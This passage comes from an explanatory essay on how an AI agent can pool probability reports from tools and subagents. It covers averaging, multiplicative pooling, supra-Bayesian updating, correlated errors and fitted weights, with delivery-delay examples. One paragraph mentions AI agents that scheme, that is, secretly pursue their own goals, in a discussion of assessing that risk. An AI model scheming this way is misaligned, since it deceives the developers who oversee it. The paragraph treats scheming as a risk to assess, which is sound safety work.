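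- It covers at least three mutually exclusive options, one of which must be true, and accepts any probabilities for them.
- The pooled probability of each option depends only on the sources' probabilities for that option.
- If every source gives an option zero probability, so does the pool.
- If every source treats two events as independent, so does the pool.

The first three conditions require linear pooling, so the proof needs only one example in which averaging makes independent events dependent. Suppose one source gives four racehorses probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9 of winning, and another gives them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Consider the events "the first or second horse wins" and "the second or third horse wins". Each source gives one event probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. Both events happen only if the second horse wins, which has probability 2/9, the product of 1/3 and 2/3,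 so each source treats the events as independent. In the equal-weight average, each event has probability 1/2, so independence would require the second horse to have probability 1/4, but it still has 2/9. Any other weights also make the events dependent, unless one source gets all the weight.

Geometric pooling violates the second condition because it rescales, so this theorem doesn't apply to it, but a result that Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 does. As Pennock and Wellman state it, the result requires at least five worlds, and the pooled probability of each world must be proportional to some function of the sources' probabilities for that world, with the same function used for every world. Under these conditions, only rules that copy one source can preserve every shared independence. Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling all have this form, so all three fail whenever two or more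 sources have nonzero weight.

A rule could avoid this result by letting the pooled probability of each world depend on everything the sources report about the other worlds. Lehrer and Wagner expected all such rules to be very difficult to describe.

Pennock and Wellman also considered a weaker requirement, that a rule preserve independence only between the basic events a modeller has named, and not between complicated combinations of them. With three or more basic events, no rule of the same form can meet even this requirement while preserving unanimity and not copying one source. A rule that doesn't have to preserve unanimity can meet it by ignoring the sources and giving every combination of events the same probability, but the resulting pool is useless.

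### Accidental independence

Laddaga raised the problem in 1977 as an objection to linear pooling. He argued that people usually decide from theory which events are independent before they assign probabilities, so a rule that doesn't preserve their agreement about independence has a serious defect.

Lehrer and Wagner replied that many independencies are just numerical coincidences. Someone who gives the four horses the probabilities above has no theory under which "the first or second wins" is independent of "the second or third wins", and probably wouldn't care to learn that it is. They see no reason to preserve such a coincidence when the sources disagree about the probabilities that produced it. They grant that independence matters in some cases, such as repeated trials, where averaging can lead to "puzzling anomalies".

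Dietrich and List similarly say that a pool should preserve only independencies that reflect the causal structure of the events. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, proposes methods for preserving "epistemically significant" independencies. These methods start from the probabilities the sources reported, instead of fixing one rule for every possible set of reports. This suits an agent because it can look at the question before deciding how to pool.

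A betting argument also supports the axiom. Elkin and Pettigrew cite an illustration by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli in which a group that violates it accepts bets that lose money whatever happens. But a linear pool is a consistent set of probabilities, so bets priced from it alone can't guarantee a loss. The agent can face a guaranteed loss if it also relies on the independence that its sources agreed on. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if both consignments are late. One part of the agent's system values it at 0.53, the average of the sources' probabilities for that outcome, while another part multiplies the averaged probabilities for each consignment and values it at 0.49. A trader could sell the agent the ticket for 0.53 and buy it back for 0.49.

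### When an agent needs the property

Independence preservation matters when a program multiplies pooled probabilities, as many reliability calculations do. An agent that pools reports on a single event doesn't need it. Suppose the factory's cooling system fails only if three pumps all fail. One source gives each pump a 0.01 chance of failing this year, another gives each a 0.10 chance, and both treat the failures as independent. Averaging the reports for each pump gives 0.055, and multiplying gives a system failure rate of about 1 in 6,000. Averaging the two sources' probabilities for the whole system gives about 1 in 2,000, roughly three times as high. This ratio grows with the number of pumps.

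Geometric pooling gives about 1 in 29,000 either way, but that consistency doesn't make the figure correct. If the pumps come from one batch and the sources disagree about the batch's quality, one pump's failure raises the probability that the others will fail. If each source is equally likely to be right about the batch, the correct figure is 1 in 2,000. An agent should multiply the pumps' failure probabilities only if learning that one pump had failed wouldn't change how much it trusts each source about the others.

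Preserving independence also matters when an agent decides what to investigate. In the linear pool, news about the first consignment changes the probability that the second is late, so the agent might pay for a tracking report on one to learn about the other, which both sources would consider a waste of money.

### Pooling the parts of a model

One solution is the premise-based approach, in which the agent pools only the basic events and calculates the rest. For the two consignments, the agent averages the reports on each delay, gets 0.70 twice, and multiplies to get 0.49. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, explain how to extend this approach to events that are not independent. To find the probability of "rain and heat", a group can pool its probabilities for rain and for heat, and then combine them using an estimate of the correlation, which might itself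 be a pool of the sources' estimates. For two delays with probability 0.70 each, the formula is

probability of both = 0.49 + 0.21 × correlation

Averaging the sources' probabilities for a stoppage gives 0.53, which is equivalent to assuming a correlation of about 0.19. With the premise-based approach, the agent has to choose the correlation explicitly.

The agent also has to decide which events are basic, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test settles this. Their approach can lose the sources' agreement about a derived event. Suppose one source is certain there will be a customs hold and no depot closure, and the other is certain of the reverse. Both are certain the delivery will be late. Averaging gives each cause a probability of 0.5, and if the agent treats the causes as independent, the probability of a late delivery is only 0.75. Dietrich and List note that such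 a consensus may be "spurious", because the sources agree on the conclusion but not on any reason for it.

If the events influence one another, the agent can use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that depend on it directly, plus a table of probabilities for each event given the events that point to it. Suppose both sources agree that a dock strike would make each consignment more likely to be late, and that the delays are otherwise independent. The agent averages the entries in their tables and gets a probability of 0.2 for a strike. For each delay, it gets 0.7 if there is a strike and 0.1 if there isn't. Each consignment then has a 0.22 chance of being late, and the chance that both are late is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.106. Treating the delays as fully independent would give 0.22², or about 0.048, which is less than half of that.

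This method preserves the agreed structure, but the result depends on the direction of the arrows. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two sources and two connected events. Averaging the tables gives the second event a probability of 0.525 if the arrow points toward it and 0.63 if the arrow points away, even though the sources' opinions don't change. They prove that no rule applied table by table can avoid this problem in general if it preserves unanimity and doesn't copy one source. The problem is less worrying when causes determine the arrows. For example, strikes delay shipments and not the other way round, so the agent can draw the arrow from strikes to delays before it sees any numbers.

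Alternatively, the agent can pool the sources' complete models geometrically. Pennock and Wellman prove that if the sources all agree that an event is independent of all the remaining events once the outcomes of certain others are known, the pooled model preserves that independence. For example, the two delays remain independent once the agent knows whether there is a strike. If the sources draw different diagrams, the agent can link any events that jointly influence a third, remove the arrowheads, and keep every link that appears in at least one diagram. The combined diagram can be much larger than the originals. Linear pooling would generally require a link between every pair of events.

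### Reporting a range

The other solution is to allow a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, study a pool that contains all the sources' opinions and every weighted average of them. For reports of 0.30 and 0.80, the pooled probability of a late delivery is the range from 0.30 to 0.80. They also consider a smaller pool of only the original opinions.

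The table compares these with linear and geometric pools that give weight to at least two sources:

| Requirement | Linear | Geometric | All weighted averages | Original opinions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning one independent event leaves the pooled probability or range for the other unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
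| Every opinion in the pool keeps the shared independence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | No | No |

The range is externally Bayesian because it includes the averages from every possible set of weights. Updating a linear pool changes its weights, but the new average is still within the updated range. If the agent learns of a dock strike, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the range from 0.30 to 0.80 becomes 0.63 to 0.94, whether the agent updates before or after pooling.

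In the original example, both kinds of pool put the probability of a second delay between 0.5 and 0.9, and learning of a first delay doesn't change these limits. But the pool of all averages includes the equal-weight average, in which the delays are correlated. The pool of original opinions has only two members, and the delays are independent in both. This difference has no practical effect for an agent whose decision rule uses only the limits of a range.

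Elkin and Pettigrew discuss another requirement, called No Regrets. The group should not pay more for a bet than it is worth by any source's probability, or sell one for less. If the agent values a bet on lateness at the linear pool's 0.55, that price is too high to buy at by the tool's probability of 0.30 and too low to sell at by the subagent's 0.80. If the agent keeps the range from 0.30 to 0.80 instead, it meets the requirement by buying only at 0.30 or less and selling only at 0.80 or more. It doesn't trade at prices in between.

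A purchasing agent can't always decline to act, though. If a backup courier costs 60 and a late delivery costs 100, booking is worthwhile at 0.80 but not at 0.30, so the agent needs a further rule. Stewart and Ojea Quintana list several. One, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, chooses the option with the best worst case. Booking costs 60 for certain, while the expected cost of not booking could be as high as 80, so the agent books. It would still book if the tool's report fell from 0.30 to 0.02, because only the more pessimistic source counts. A rule by Isaac Levi permits any option that is best according to at least one opinion in the pool. Here it permits both booking and not booking, so the agent needs a tie-breaker.

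Ranges also never get narrower as the agent adds sources. If nine more tools report 0.30, the range is still 0.30 to 0.80. Robert Nau objected that more opinions ought to be able to increase precision, and that this kind of pooling can't give better-informed sources more weight. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that they aim to find common ground among people who disagree, and that a larger group will naturally have less of it. They expect the group to reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, although new evidence can temporarily widen a range. *Radical pooling and imprecise probabilities* extends their approach to sources that report ranges instead of single probabilities, according to its abstract.

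This reply is reasonable for a committee starting an inquiry, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide today whether to book a courier. For such an agent, a range is most useful for checking whether the weights affect the decision. If the courier cost only 20, every weighted average of 0.30 and 0.80 would favour booking. If the threshold falls inside the range, the agent has to judge how much weight to give each report. Stewart and Ojea Quintana distinguish finding common ground from treating opinions as evidence, and say that in the second case a source's reliability should enter through the likelihood of its report.

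## Treating each report as evidence

The purchasing agent can see from the range of 0.30 to 0.80 how far its sources disagree, but not how much to trust either of them. If it has a record of their past reports, it can treat a new report as evidence, as it would a news story about a dock strike. It uses the record to estimate how many times as likely that report is before a late delivery as before a punctual one, then updates its own prior with this likelihood ratio.

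Treating each report as evidence is called supra-Bayesian pooling. Peter Morris introduced it in 1974, in work on how decision makers should use experts, and the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Simon French developed it over the following decade. French distinguished the "expert problem", in which one decision maker consults several advisers, from the problem of a group that must agree on a shared probability. An agent with tools and subagents faces the expert problem.

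### The prior, the model of the sources and the update

The agent begins with its own prior. If a fifth of all deliveries are late, the prior odds of lateness are 0.25.

Next, it needs a model of what each source reports when a delivery is going to be late and when it isn't. Suppose the agent's logs contain these frequencies:

| Report | Before late deliveries | Before punctual deliveries | Likelihood ratio |
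|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns about 0.30 | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Subagent returns about 0.80 | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The last step is Bayes' theorem. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.125, which is a credence of 0.53.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the sources' reports are independent both among late deliveries and among punctual ones. Otherwise, the agent has to look up how often the two reports occur together in each group. If this pair came before 4% of late deliveries and 2% of punctual ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the credence 0.33.

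The number 0.80 is only a label in this calculation. The result would be the same if the subagent wrote "very likely" instead, provided it did so as often as it reports 0.80, both before late deliveries and before punctual ones. So the sources don't have to be calibrated. The method even works for a subagent that misreads the question and gives its confidence in its own answer. If it reports 0.80 before a larger share of punctual deliveries than late ones, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and the report lowers the agent's credence in lateness.

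### Independent evidence and a shared prior

An agent without logs can build the model from assumptions about how its sources reached their numbers. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, works out the case in which all sources start from the same prior and each then updates on private evidence. The pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. For a yes/no question, the derivation takes three steps:

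1. Each source's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its evidence. The agent can therefore recover that ratio by dividing the reported odds by the prior odds.
2. An agent that had all the evidence would multiply the prior odds by every source's likelihood ratio.
3. Substituting the first step into the second gives

pooled odds = odds₁ × … × oddsₙ / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

The product of the reports contains the prior n times, and the division leaves it in once. With more than two options, the agent does the same for each option k and rescales, where P₀ is the shared prior:

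P(k) = c · P₁(k) · … · Pₙ(k) / P₀(k)ⁿ⁻¹

If the prior gives every option the same probability, the division makes no difference, and the rule is plain multiplicative pooling. The agent needs to know what each source believed before and after seeing its evidence, but it doesn't need the evidence itself, which doesn't appear in the formula.

Dietrich's opening example is a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 0.70. With three members, the pooled credence depends on where they started:

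| Shared prior | Pooled credence |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |

In the bottom row, every member has found evidence against the hypothesis, and together they have found a lot of it. The average is 0.70 in all four rows.

If the sources started from different priors, the agent divides the odds implied by each report by that source's prior odds. Suppose the tool started from the base rate of 0.20, but the subagent knew nothing about the factory's suppliers and started from 0.50. Their reports of 0.30 and 0.80 then correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.7 and 4. Combined with the agent's own prior of 0.20, these give a credence of 0.63. If the subagent had also started from 0.20, the result would have been 0.87.

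Often the agent won't know a source's prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that if the agent multiplies its probabilities by the source's anyway, the result is the same as if it had first multiplied their two priors together and then updated on everyone's evidence. They think this can be desirable if the source's prior reflects knowledge that the agent lacks, such as long experience with similar cases. A subagent's prior may reflect relevant text from its training, but it may also be a bias, and the agent can't tell which from a single report.

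The same correction works when all the sources have read the same document. In the earlier example of a shared notice and two private clues, both subagents reported odds of 4/3, but the evidence as a whole supported odds of 4/9. The notice alone had given them both starting odds of 4. Multiplying their reports and dividing once by the starting odds gives 4/3 × 4/3 ÷ 4 = 4/9. If the agent doesn't know those starting odds, it could ask a third subagent for its credence after reading only the notice.

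Multiplication can also fail when the agent applies it to the wrong variable. In Neyman's coin example, multiplying the experts' credences gave the next flip a 4/5 chance of heads instead of 3/4, because the experts' flips are independent only once we know the coin's bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend pooling opinions about the bias itself. After seeing one head, each expert has a probability density of 2x for a bias of x. Multiplying the two densities and rescaling gives 3x², which has a mean of 3/4. Similarly, if two subagents have separate evidence about a dock strike, the agent should pool their credences in the strike first and then work out the chance of a delay.

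### Why private evidence leads to multiplication

Dietrich and List reach the same family of rules from individualwise Bayesianity, the axiom that one source's private evidence must have the same effect before pooling as after it. Their proof that only multiplicative rules satisfy it is short:

1. Start with every source giving all options the same probability, and call the resulting pool Q.
2. Suppose the first source's real opinion is P₁. It would hold that opinion if it had started from equal probabilities and seen evidence whose likelihoods were proportional to P₁. By the axiom, this change multiplies the pool by P₁ and rescales it.
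3. Do the same for each of the other sources. The pool is now proportional to Q · P₁ · … · Pₙ.

The only choice left is Q. If no source has private evidence, they all report the shared prior, and the pool should return that prior too. Q must therefore be proportional to 1/P₀ⁿ⁻¹, which is Dietrich's correction.

### The order in which the agent hears its sources

An agent often hears from its sources one at a time, and a report on one question also changes the agent's credences about others. Pettigrew and Weisberg study a two-step procedure for making these updates. The agent first merges the source's credence in a claim with its own. In the second step, called Jeffrey conditionalization, it keeps its conditional credences (what it would believe about other matters if the claim were true, and if it were false) and reweights them by the new credence.

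Their worked example carries over to the factory. The agent starts with these credences:

| | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No strike | 0.2 | 0.4 |

One source reports a 0.8 probability of a strike, and another reports a 0.6 probability of a late delivery. If the agent merges the reports by multiplicative pooling, its credence in a late delivery ends at 0.72 whichever report it hears first. If it averages them, its credence ends at 0.59 when it hears the strike report first and 0.63 when it hears the delivery report first.

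With multiplicative pooling, the agent uses the strike report to multiply the top row by 8 and the bottom row by 2. It uses the lateness report to multiply the left column by 6 and the right column by 4, then rescales the table. The order in which it applies the reports doesn't affect the result.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplicative pooling, or upco, is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant among those with four properties:

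- Monotonicity: if the source reports 0.50, a higher starting credence leads to a higher result.
- Uniformity preservation: if the agent and the source are both at 0.50, the result is 0.50.
- Continuity: a gradual change in one credence doesn't make the result jump.
- Symmetry: swapping the agent's credence with the source's doesn't change the result.

They acknowledge that symmetry is often inappropriate, because one party may be more competent or better informed.

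Uniformity preservation is also questionable for an agent, since it amounts to assuming that the source started from an even prior. A subagent that started from 0.20 and now reports 0.50 has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agent was at 0.50 and has not seen this evidence, it should move to 0.80. An agent that divides out a fixed prior for each source gives up uniformity preservation, but the order of the reports still doesn't matter, because each one multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

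### Equally correlated reports

It is a strong assumption that an agent's sources provide independent evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different language models make correlated errors. Supra-Bayesian pooling can account for these correlations if the agent has a model of them. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* notes that most of the early literature assumed the sources' errors were jointly normal, which leads to a simple formula.

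Let x₁, …, xₙ be the log-odds that the sources report. Suppose the prior is 0.50 and the following conditions hold:

- When the delivery is going to be late, each report is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. When it is going to be on time, the mean is −m and the variance is the same.
- Each source is calibrated on its own.
- Given the outcome, every pair of reports has correlation r.

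The derivation is as follows:

1. For a single report x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2mx/v. With an even prior, this is also the correct log-odds after hearing the report. A calibrated source reports the correct log-odds, so 2mx/v = x, and v = 2m.
2. The differences between the reports have the same distribution whether the delivery is late or not, and they are independent of the average. So everything the reports reveal about the outcome is in their average. The average has mean m or −m and variance v[1 + (n−1)r]/n.
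3. Applying the first step to the average instead of a single report gives

pooled log-odds = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / [1 + (n−1)r]

If five sources all report 0.80, their log-odds are 1.39 each and 6.93 in total. The pooled credence depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Divisor | Pooled credence | Equivalent number of independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.993 | 3.6 |
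| 0.25 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 1 |

When r is 0, the agent adds the log-odds, which is multiplicative pooling. When r is 1, it divides their sum by the number of sources, which is geometric pooling. When r is between 0 and 1, the formula extremizes the geometric pool by a factor of n/[1 + (n−1)r]. This factor is the equivalent number of independent reports in the last column. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the same expression to Clemen and Winkler, who derived it for estimates with normal errors.

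Adding correlated sources soon stops helping. As the number of sources grows, the equivalent number of independent reports approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between reports. At a correlation of 0.5, even 100 reports of 0.80 count for slightly less than two independent ones, and no number of such reports can raise the agent's credence above 0.94.

If the prior isn't 0.5, the agent subtracts the prior log-odds from each report, applies the formula, and adds the prior log-odds back once. With a prior of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.5, reports of 0.30 and 0.80 give 0.69, compared with 0.87 if the sources were independent.

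The formula is exact only for normal distributions, but it can be a fair approximation elsewhere. Shao and colleagues set up a case in which each report is a plain yes or no that is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, slightly less than the 1.88 the formula gives. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, again slightly less than the formula's 1.36.

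A theorem by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, which Pettigrew and Weisberg describe as a problem about serving two masters, helps explain why pure averaging appears only at the end of the scale. Suppose an agent would adopt either source's credence if it heard from that source alone. If it also plans to average the two whenever they differ, it must be certain that they never will. Zhang later extended this, for finitely many possibilities, to every rule that always gives a result strictly between two differing reports. For a yes/no question, that includes geometric pooling. Similarly, the normal model calls for pure averaging only when the correlation r is exactly 1, which makes the reports identical. If calibrated sources like these ever disagree, r is below 1 and the agent should extremize at least a little.

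### Which axioms survive

As a function of the reports, supra-Bayesian pooling breaks most of the axioms in the earlier sections:

- **Unanimity preservation** fails when sources that agree have independent evidence.
- **Marginalization and eventwise independence** fail because the agent uses the full reports, as it must to find the monster under the third bed.
- **Independence preservation** fails if the agent doesn't know which source is reliable, because the outcome of one event then changes how much it trusts each source about the other.
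- **External Bayesianity** fails if the agent keeps the same model of its sources after they have all read the same news, because it then counts the news once for each source.

Individualwise Bayesianity holds if the sources' evidence is independent given the truth and the agent models it correctly.

In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich distinguishes six kinds of group Bayesianism, according to whether all members, one member or some members learn a piece of information, and whether the group has a credence in the event they learn. Supra-Bayesian pooling violates all six. Dietrich also objects that it produces the beliefs of an outside planner, not those of the group.

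The second complaint is not a problem for an AI agent, because the agent is the planner and wants a credence of its own. The first is less serious than it sounds. When the agent learns that both sources have read the strike story, it should revise its model of what they will report. It then gets the same answer whether the story reaches it before or after the reports, because it has updated on the same total information, although no fixed formula describes the update.

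Advocates of this approach, including Lindley, look for consistency in the agent's whole probability model rather than in a formula. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) supports their view by proving that no method given only the reports can, in general, distinguish copies of one piece of evidence from independent confirmation, even though the two cases call for different credences. A fixed formula must therefore give the same answer in both cases, whatever axioms it satisfies.

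The axioms are still useful to an agent that can't write down a full model. An agent that finds its rule violates external Bayesianity, for instance, knows to check whether its sources relied on the same information.

### Where the model of the sources comes from

The most common objection is practical, and Dietrich says that it is unclear where the likelihoods would come from and that a group might find it harder to agree on them than on the original question. The second problem doesn't arise for a single agent, but the first is serious. If an agent sorts each source's reports into ten bands, two sources produce 100 possible combinations and five produce 100,000. The agent needs to know how probable each combination is when the delivery is late and when it is on time. Even years of logs would have no examples of nearly all these combinations, so the agent has to simplify by assuming independence,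 equal correlation or some other structure.

Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that an agent should do the full update if it can. They argue for a simple formula because an agent may lack the priors or computing time that the full update requires, and because upco gives the same answer as the full update in many cases.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agent developers should build such models, and that the place for them is the program that directs the tools and subagents. The language models themselves don't have to reason by Bayes' theorem. The directing program treats each message as an observation, and the developer fits a model to past tasks that converts a message into a probability of the outcome. For a yes/no outcome, the update is

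new odds = old odds × (odds given the message / base-rate odds)^α

The division removes the base rate, as in Dietrich's correction. The exponent α reduces the effect of sources that are noisy, badly calibrated or dependent on others. Suppose 20% of deliveries are late overall, but 65% are late when the subagent sends a message like the current one. The likelihood ratio is then 7.4, and the agent's credence rises from 0.20 to 0.65 if α is 1, but only to 0.41 if α is 0.5. The equal-correlation formula is a special case in which every source has an α of 1/[1 + (n−1)r].

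One example in the proposal is an agent that writes code. It keeps a credence that the current program will pass all its tests, and updates it using messages from a safety checker and other subagents. It asks for another opinion only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the call. Tests provide a clear outcome for each task, so the developer can collect the necessary data quickly. The proposal is a position paper and doesn't include an experiment.

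Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this general kind in *LEAP*. It needs no log of past reports. In each call, a language model receives the question and one retrieved passage, and returns labels for how strongly the passage supports each answer, along with a key for the passage's original source. A program converts the labels into likelihoods, keeps one passage from each original source, multiplies the remaining likelihoods by the prior, and rescales the result. The prior comes from historical data where these exist, and otherwise usually from a separate call that is given no evidence.

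On a diagnostic set of questions, this method had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.239 for a linear pool and 0.269 for a single prompt containing all the evidence. In the main comparison with the single prompt, the method had a better Brier score with three of five language models and a slightly worse one with the other two. So an agent can get useful likelihoods from a language model even if nobody has recorded how the agent's sources behave. But it needs the passages themselves, which it can't get from a source that returns only a number.

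### Dependence on the agent's prior

Two agents with the same reports and the same model of the sources can reach different credences if their priors differ. In the logs example, the two reports had a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5, which gives a credence of 0.19 if the prior is 0.05 and 0.82 if the prior is 0.50.

Choosing a prior is difficult for a committee because someone has to decide whose to use, but an agent can usually start from a base rate. Using a formula with no visible prior doesn't avoid the problem, since multiplying the odds without a correction is right only if the sources started from an even prior. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the prior was the most valuable component. Removing it raised the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.281, which was worse than the single prompt's score.

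If the base rate is uncertain, the agent can calculate the base rate at which its decision would change. Suppose booking a backup courier is worthwhile once the agent's credence that a delivery will be late passes 0.60, or odds of 1.5. With a likelihood ratio of 4.5, this happens when the prior odds pass 1/3, which is a probability of 1/4. The agent therefore only needs to judge whether more than a quarter of such deliveries are late.

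### Errors in the assumed correlation

Misjudging how correlated the sources are can do more damage than using a slightly wrong prior. If five sources each report 0.80 and the true correlation is 0.5, the correct credence is 0.91, but an agent that assumes independence gets 0.999. It will be wrong in about 1 in 11 such cases, when it expects to be wrong in about 1 in 1,000.

In this example, assuming independence when the correlation is 0.5 lowers the expected log score by 0.32, while assuming a correlation of 0.5 when the sources are independent lowers it by only 0.09. An agent that has to guess the correlation therefore has a reason to guess high. Close agreement among the reports also suggests a high correlation, because independent sources would normally differ more.

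*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a higher-stakes case in which developers have several research papers, each suggesting that a new AI agent is probably not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If all the papers rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, the chance of scheming is much higher than if the papers were independent evidence.

Bara measured this kind of overconfidence in more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that reported on synthetic documents. When the number of reports on a single document rose from 1 to 32, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26% for a method that assumed independence. The errors in repeated readings of a document had a correlation of 0.72, so by the formula above, 32 such readings reduce reading error only as much as 1.4 independent readings would. A method that included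 the correlation was well calibrated. The overconfidence also disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate documents.

Telling the model to count each source only once, a popular remedy, can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction in the yes/no world described above, with two sources that each send three reports. The prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so the correct credence was known exactly. With an even prior and six independent "yes" reports, the correct credence is 0.98, but counting each source once gives 0.78.

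The effect of the instruction depended on the model. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the correct credence rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its distance fell by 0.014. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the distance by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when all reports from a source were copies. Developers therefore have to test whether such an instruction improves the answers of the model they use, since a model's following it is weak evidence that it helps.

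Moderate errors in the likelihoods may be tolerable in practice. When Chen and colleagues halved the strength of every likelihood, the Brier score rose only from 0.206 to 0.217, and when they doubled it, the score rose to 0.214. Removing the step that keeps one passage per original source did more harm, raising the Brier score to 0.230 and the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest further protections, including smaller exponents and passing the decision to a person when the agent's confidence is fragile. The agent can test for fragility by repeating the calculation with several values of the correlation r. For five reports of 0.80, every r from 0 to 1 gives a credence of at least 0.80, so an agent with a threshold of 0.60 can book the courier without knowing r. With a threshold of 0.95, it needs to know whether r is above or below about 0.34.

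The strongest models can do the arithmetic. In Shao and colleagues' test with independent reports, following the instruction increased the error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044, which equals the error of the count-once rule itself. Both models were therefore giving almost exactly the correct credence without the instruction. However, they had been told how the reports arose, which an agent usually has to find out for itself.

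## Setting weights when AI sources share errors

The purchasing agent usually can't tell in advance how much its sources' evidence overlaps, but it can estimate this from past deliveries. For each delivery, it needs the reports it received and a record of whether the parts were late. It can then look for the weights that would have produced the best forecasts. With too few deliveries, the weights will mostly fit chance patterns in the records, and a plain average would do better.

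### How fitting works

For a yes/no question, the usual method is logistic regression on the reported log-odds x₁, …, xₙ:

pooled log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

A program chooses the constant a and the coefficients b₁, …, bₙ that give the highest total log score on past questions. If a is zero, coefficients that sum to one give geometric pooling, and coefficients of one each give multiplicative pooling. The constant corrects sources that report "late" too often or too rarely. (Some systems instead let each source set its own weight through a wager.)

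A source's best coefficient depends on how informative it is and on what the other sources already supply. Take the normal model behind the equal-correlation formula, with two calibrated sources and a prior of one half, but let one source be more informative. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the sources' log-odds among deliveries with the same outcome, and let r be the correlation between their reports among those deliveries. For calibrated sources in this model, a larger s means more informative reports. The correct coefficients are

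b₁ = (1 − r·s₂/s₁) / (1 − r²)

b₂ = (1 − r·s₁/s₂) / (1 − r²)

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the first source typically reports about 0.88 before a late delivery, and the second about 0.62.

| Correlation r | Coefficient of the better source | Coefficient of the weaker source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.43 | −1.14 |

At an error correlation of 0.5, the weaker source adds nothing. Above 0.5, its weight is negative, because the agent uses its report mainly to estimate and subtract the error that both sources share.

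The same formula shows that fitted weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. With 40 past deliveries, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12. A correlation of 0.38 would raise the weaker source's coefficient from 0 to 0.28, and a correlation of 0.62 would lower it to −0.39.

An agent can also adjust its weights after every outcome instead of fitting them all at once. Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm that does this for geometric pooling. After T questions, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant multiple of √T log T, so the average excess per question shrinks toward zero. The guarantee requires calibrated sources, or at least sources that never understate an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. Small models that report near-certainty whether or not they are right don't meet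 this condition.

### Extremizing and its limits

An agent can take an equal-weight average and fit only the factor by which to extremize it, instead of fitting a coefficient for each source. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2014 papers on this method. Ville Satopää and colleagues developed a log-odds model in which a single parameter sets how far to extremize. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing: forecasters report probabilities too close to one half, and each forecaster has only part of the available information.

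The second reason weakens as the forecasters' information overlaps more. In the equal-correlation formula, the right extremizing factor equals the number of sources when the correlation is zero and falls to one as the correlation rises to one. In 2016, Satopää and colleagues modelled partial overlap directly and related the right amount of extremizing to the diversity of the forecasters' information.

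Extremizing also can't correct a bias toward one answer. A factor above one helps with forecasts that are too close to one half, like those of *AIA Forecaster*. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave forecasts of "yes" that were 7 to 14 percentage points too high on average, across 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If a pool is at 0.55 and the right credence is 0.43, extremizing moves the pool the wrong way, so the agent also needs the constant a.

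### Pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench

Early results suggested that simple pooling was enough. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared 12 language models with 925 human forecasters and found no statistically detectable difference between the two crowds. With only 31 questions, though, the study could have missed a sizeable gap.

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger test with ForecastBench, which collects forecasts from language models and scores them as events resolve. They chose one configuration from each model family and sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 subquestions that every member had answered. In each group, they identified the strongest forecaster and asked whether any two of the others could match it together. This gave 1,121 pairs. They fitted each pair's coefficients on about half of the subquestions and scored the pair on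 the rest:

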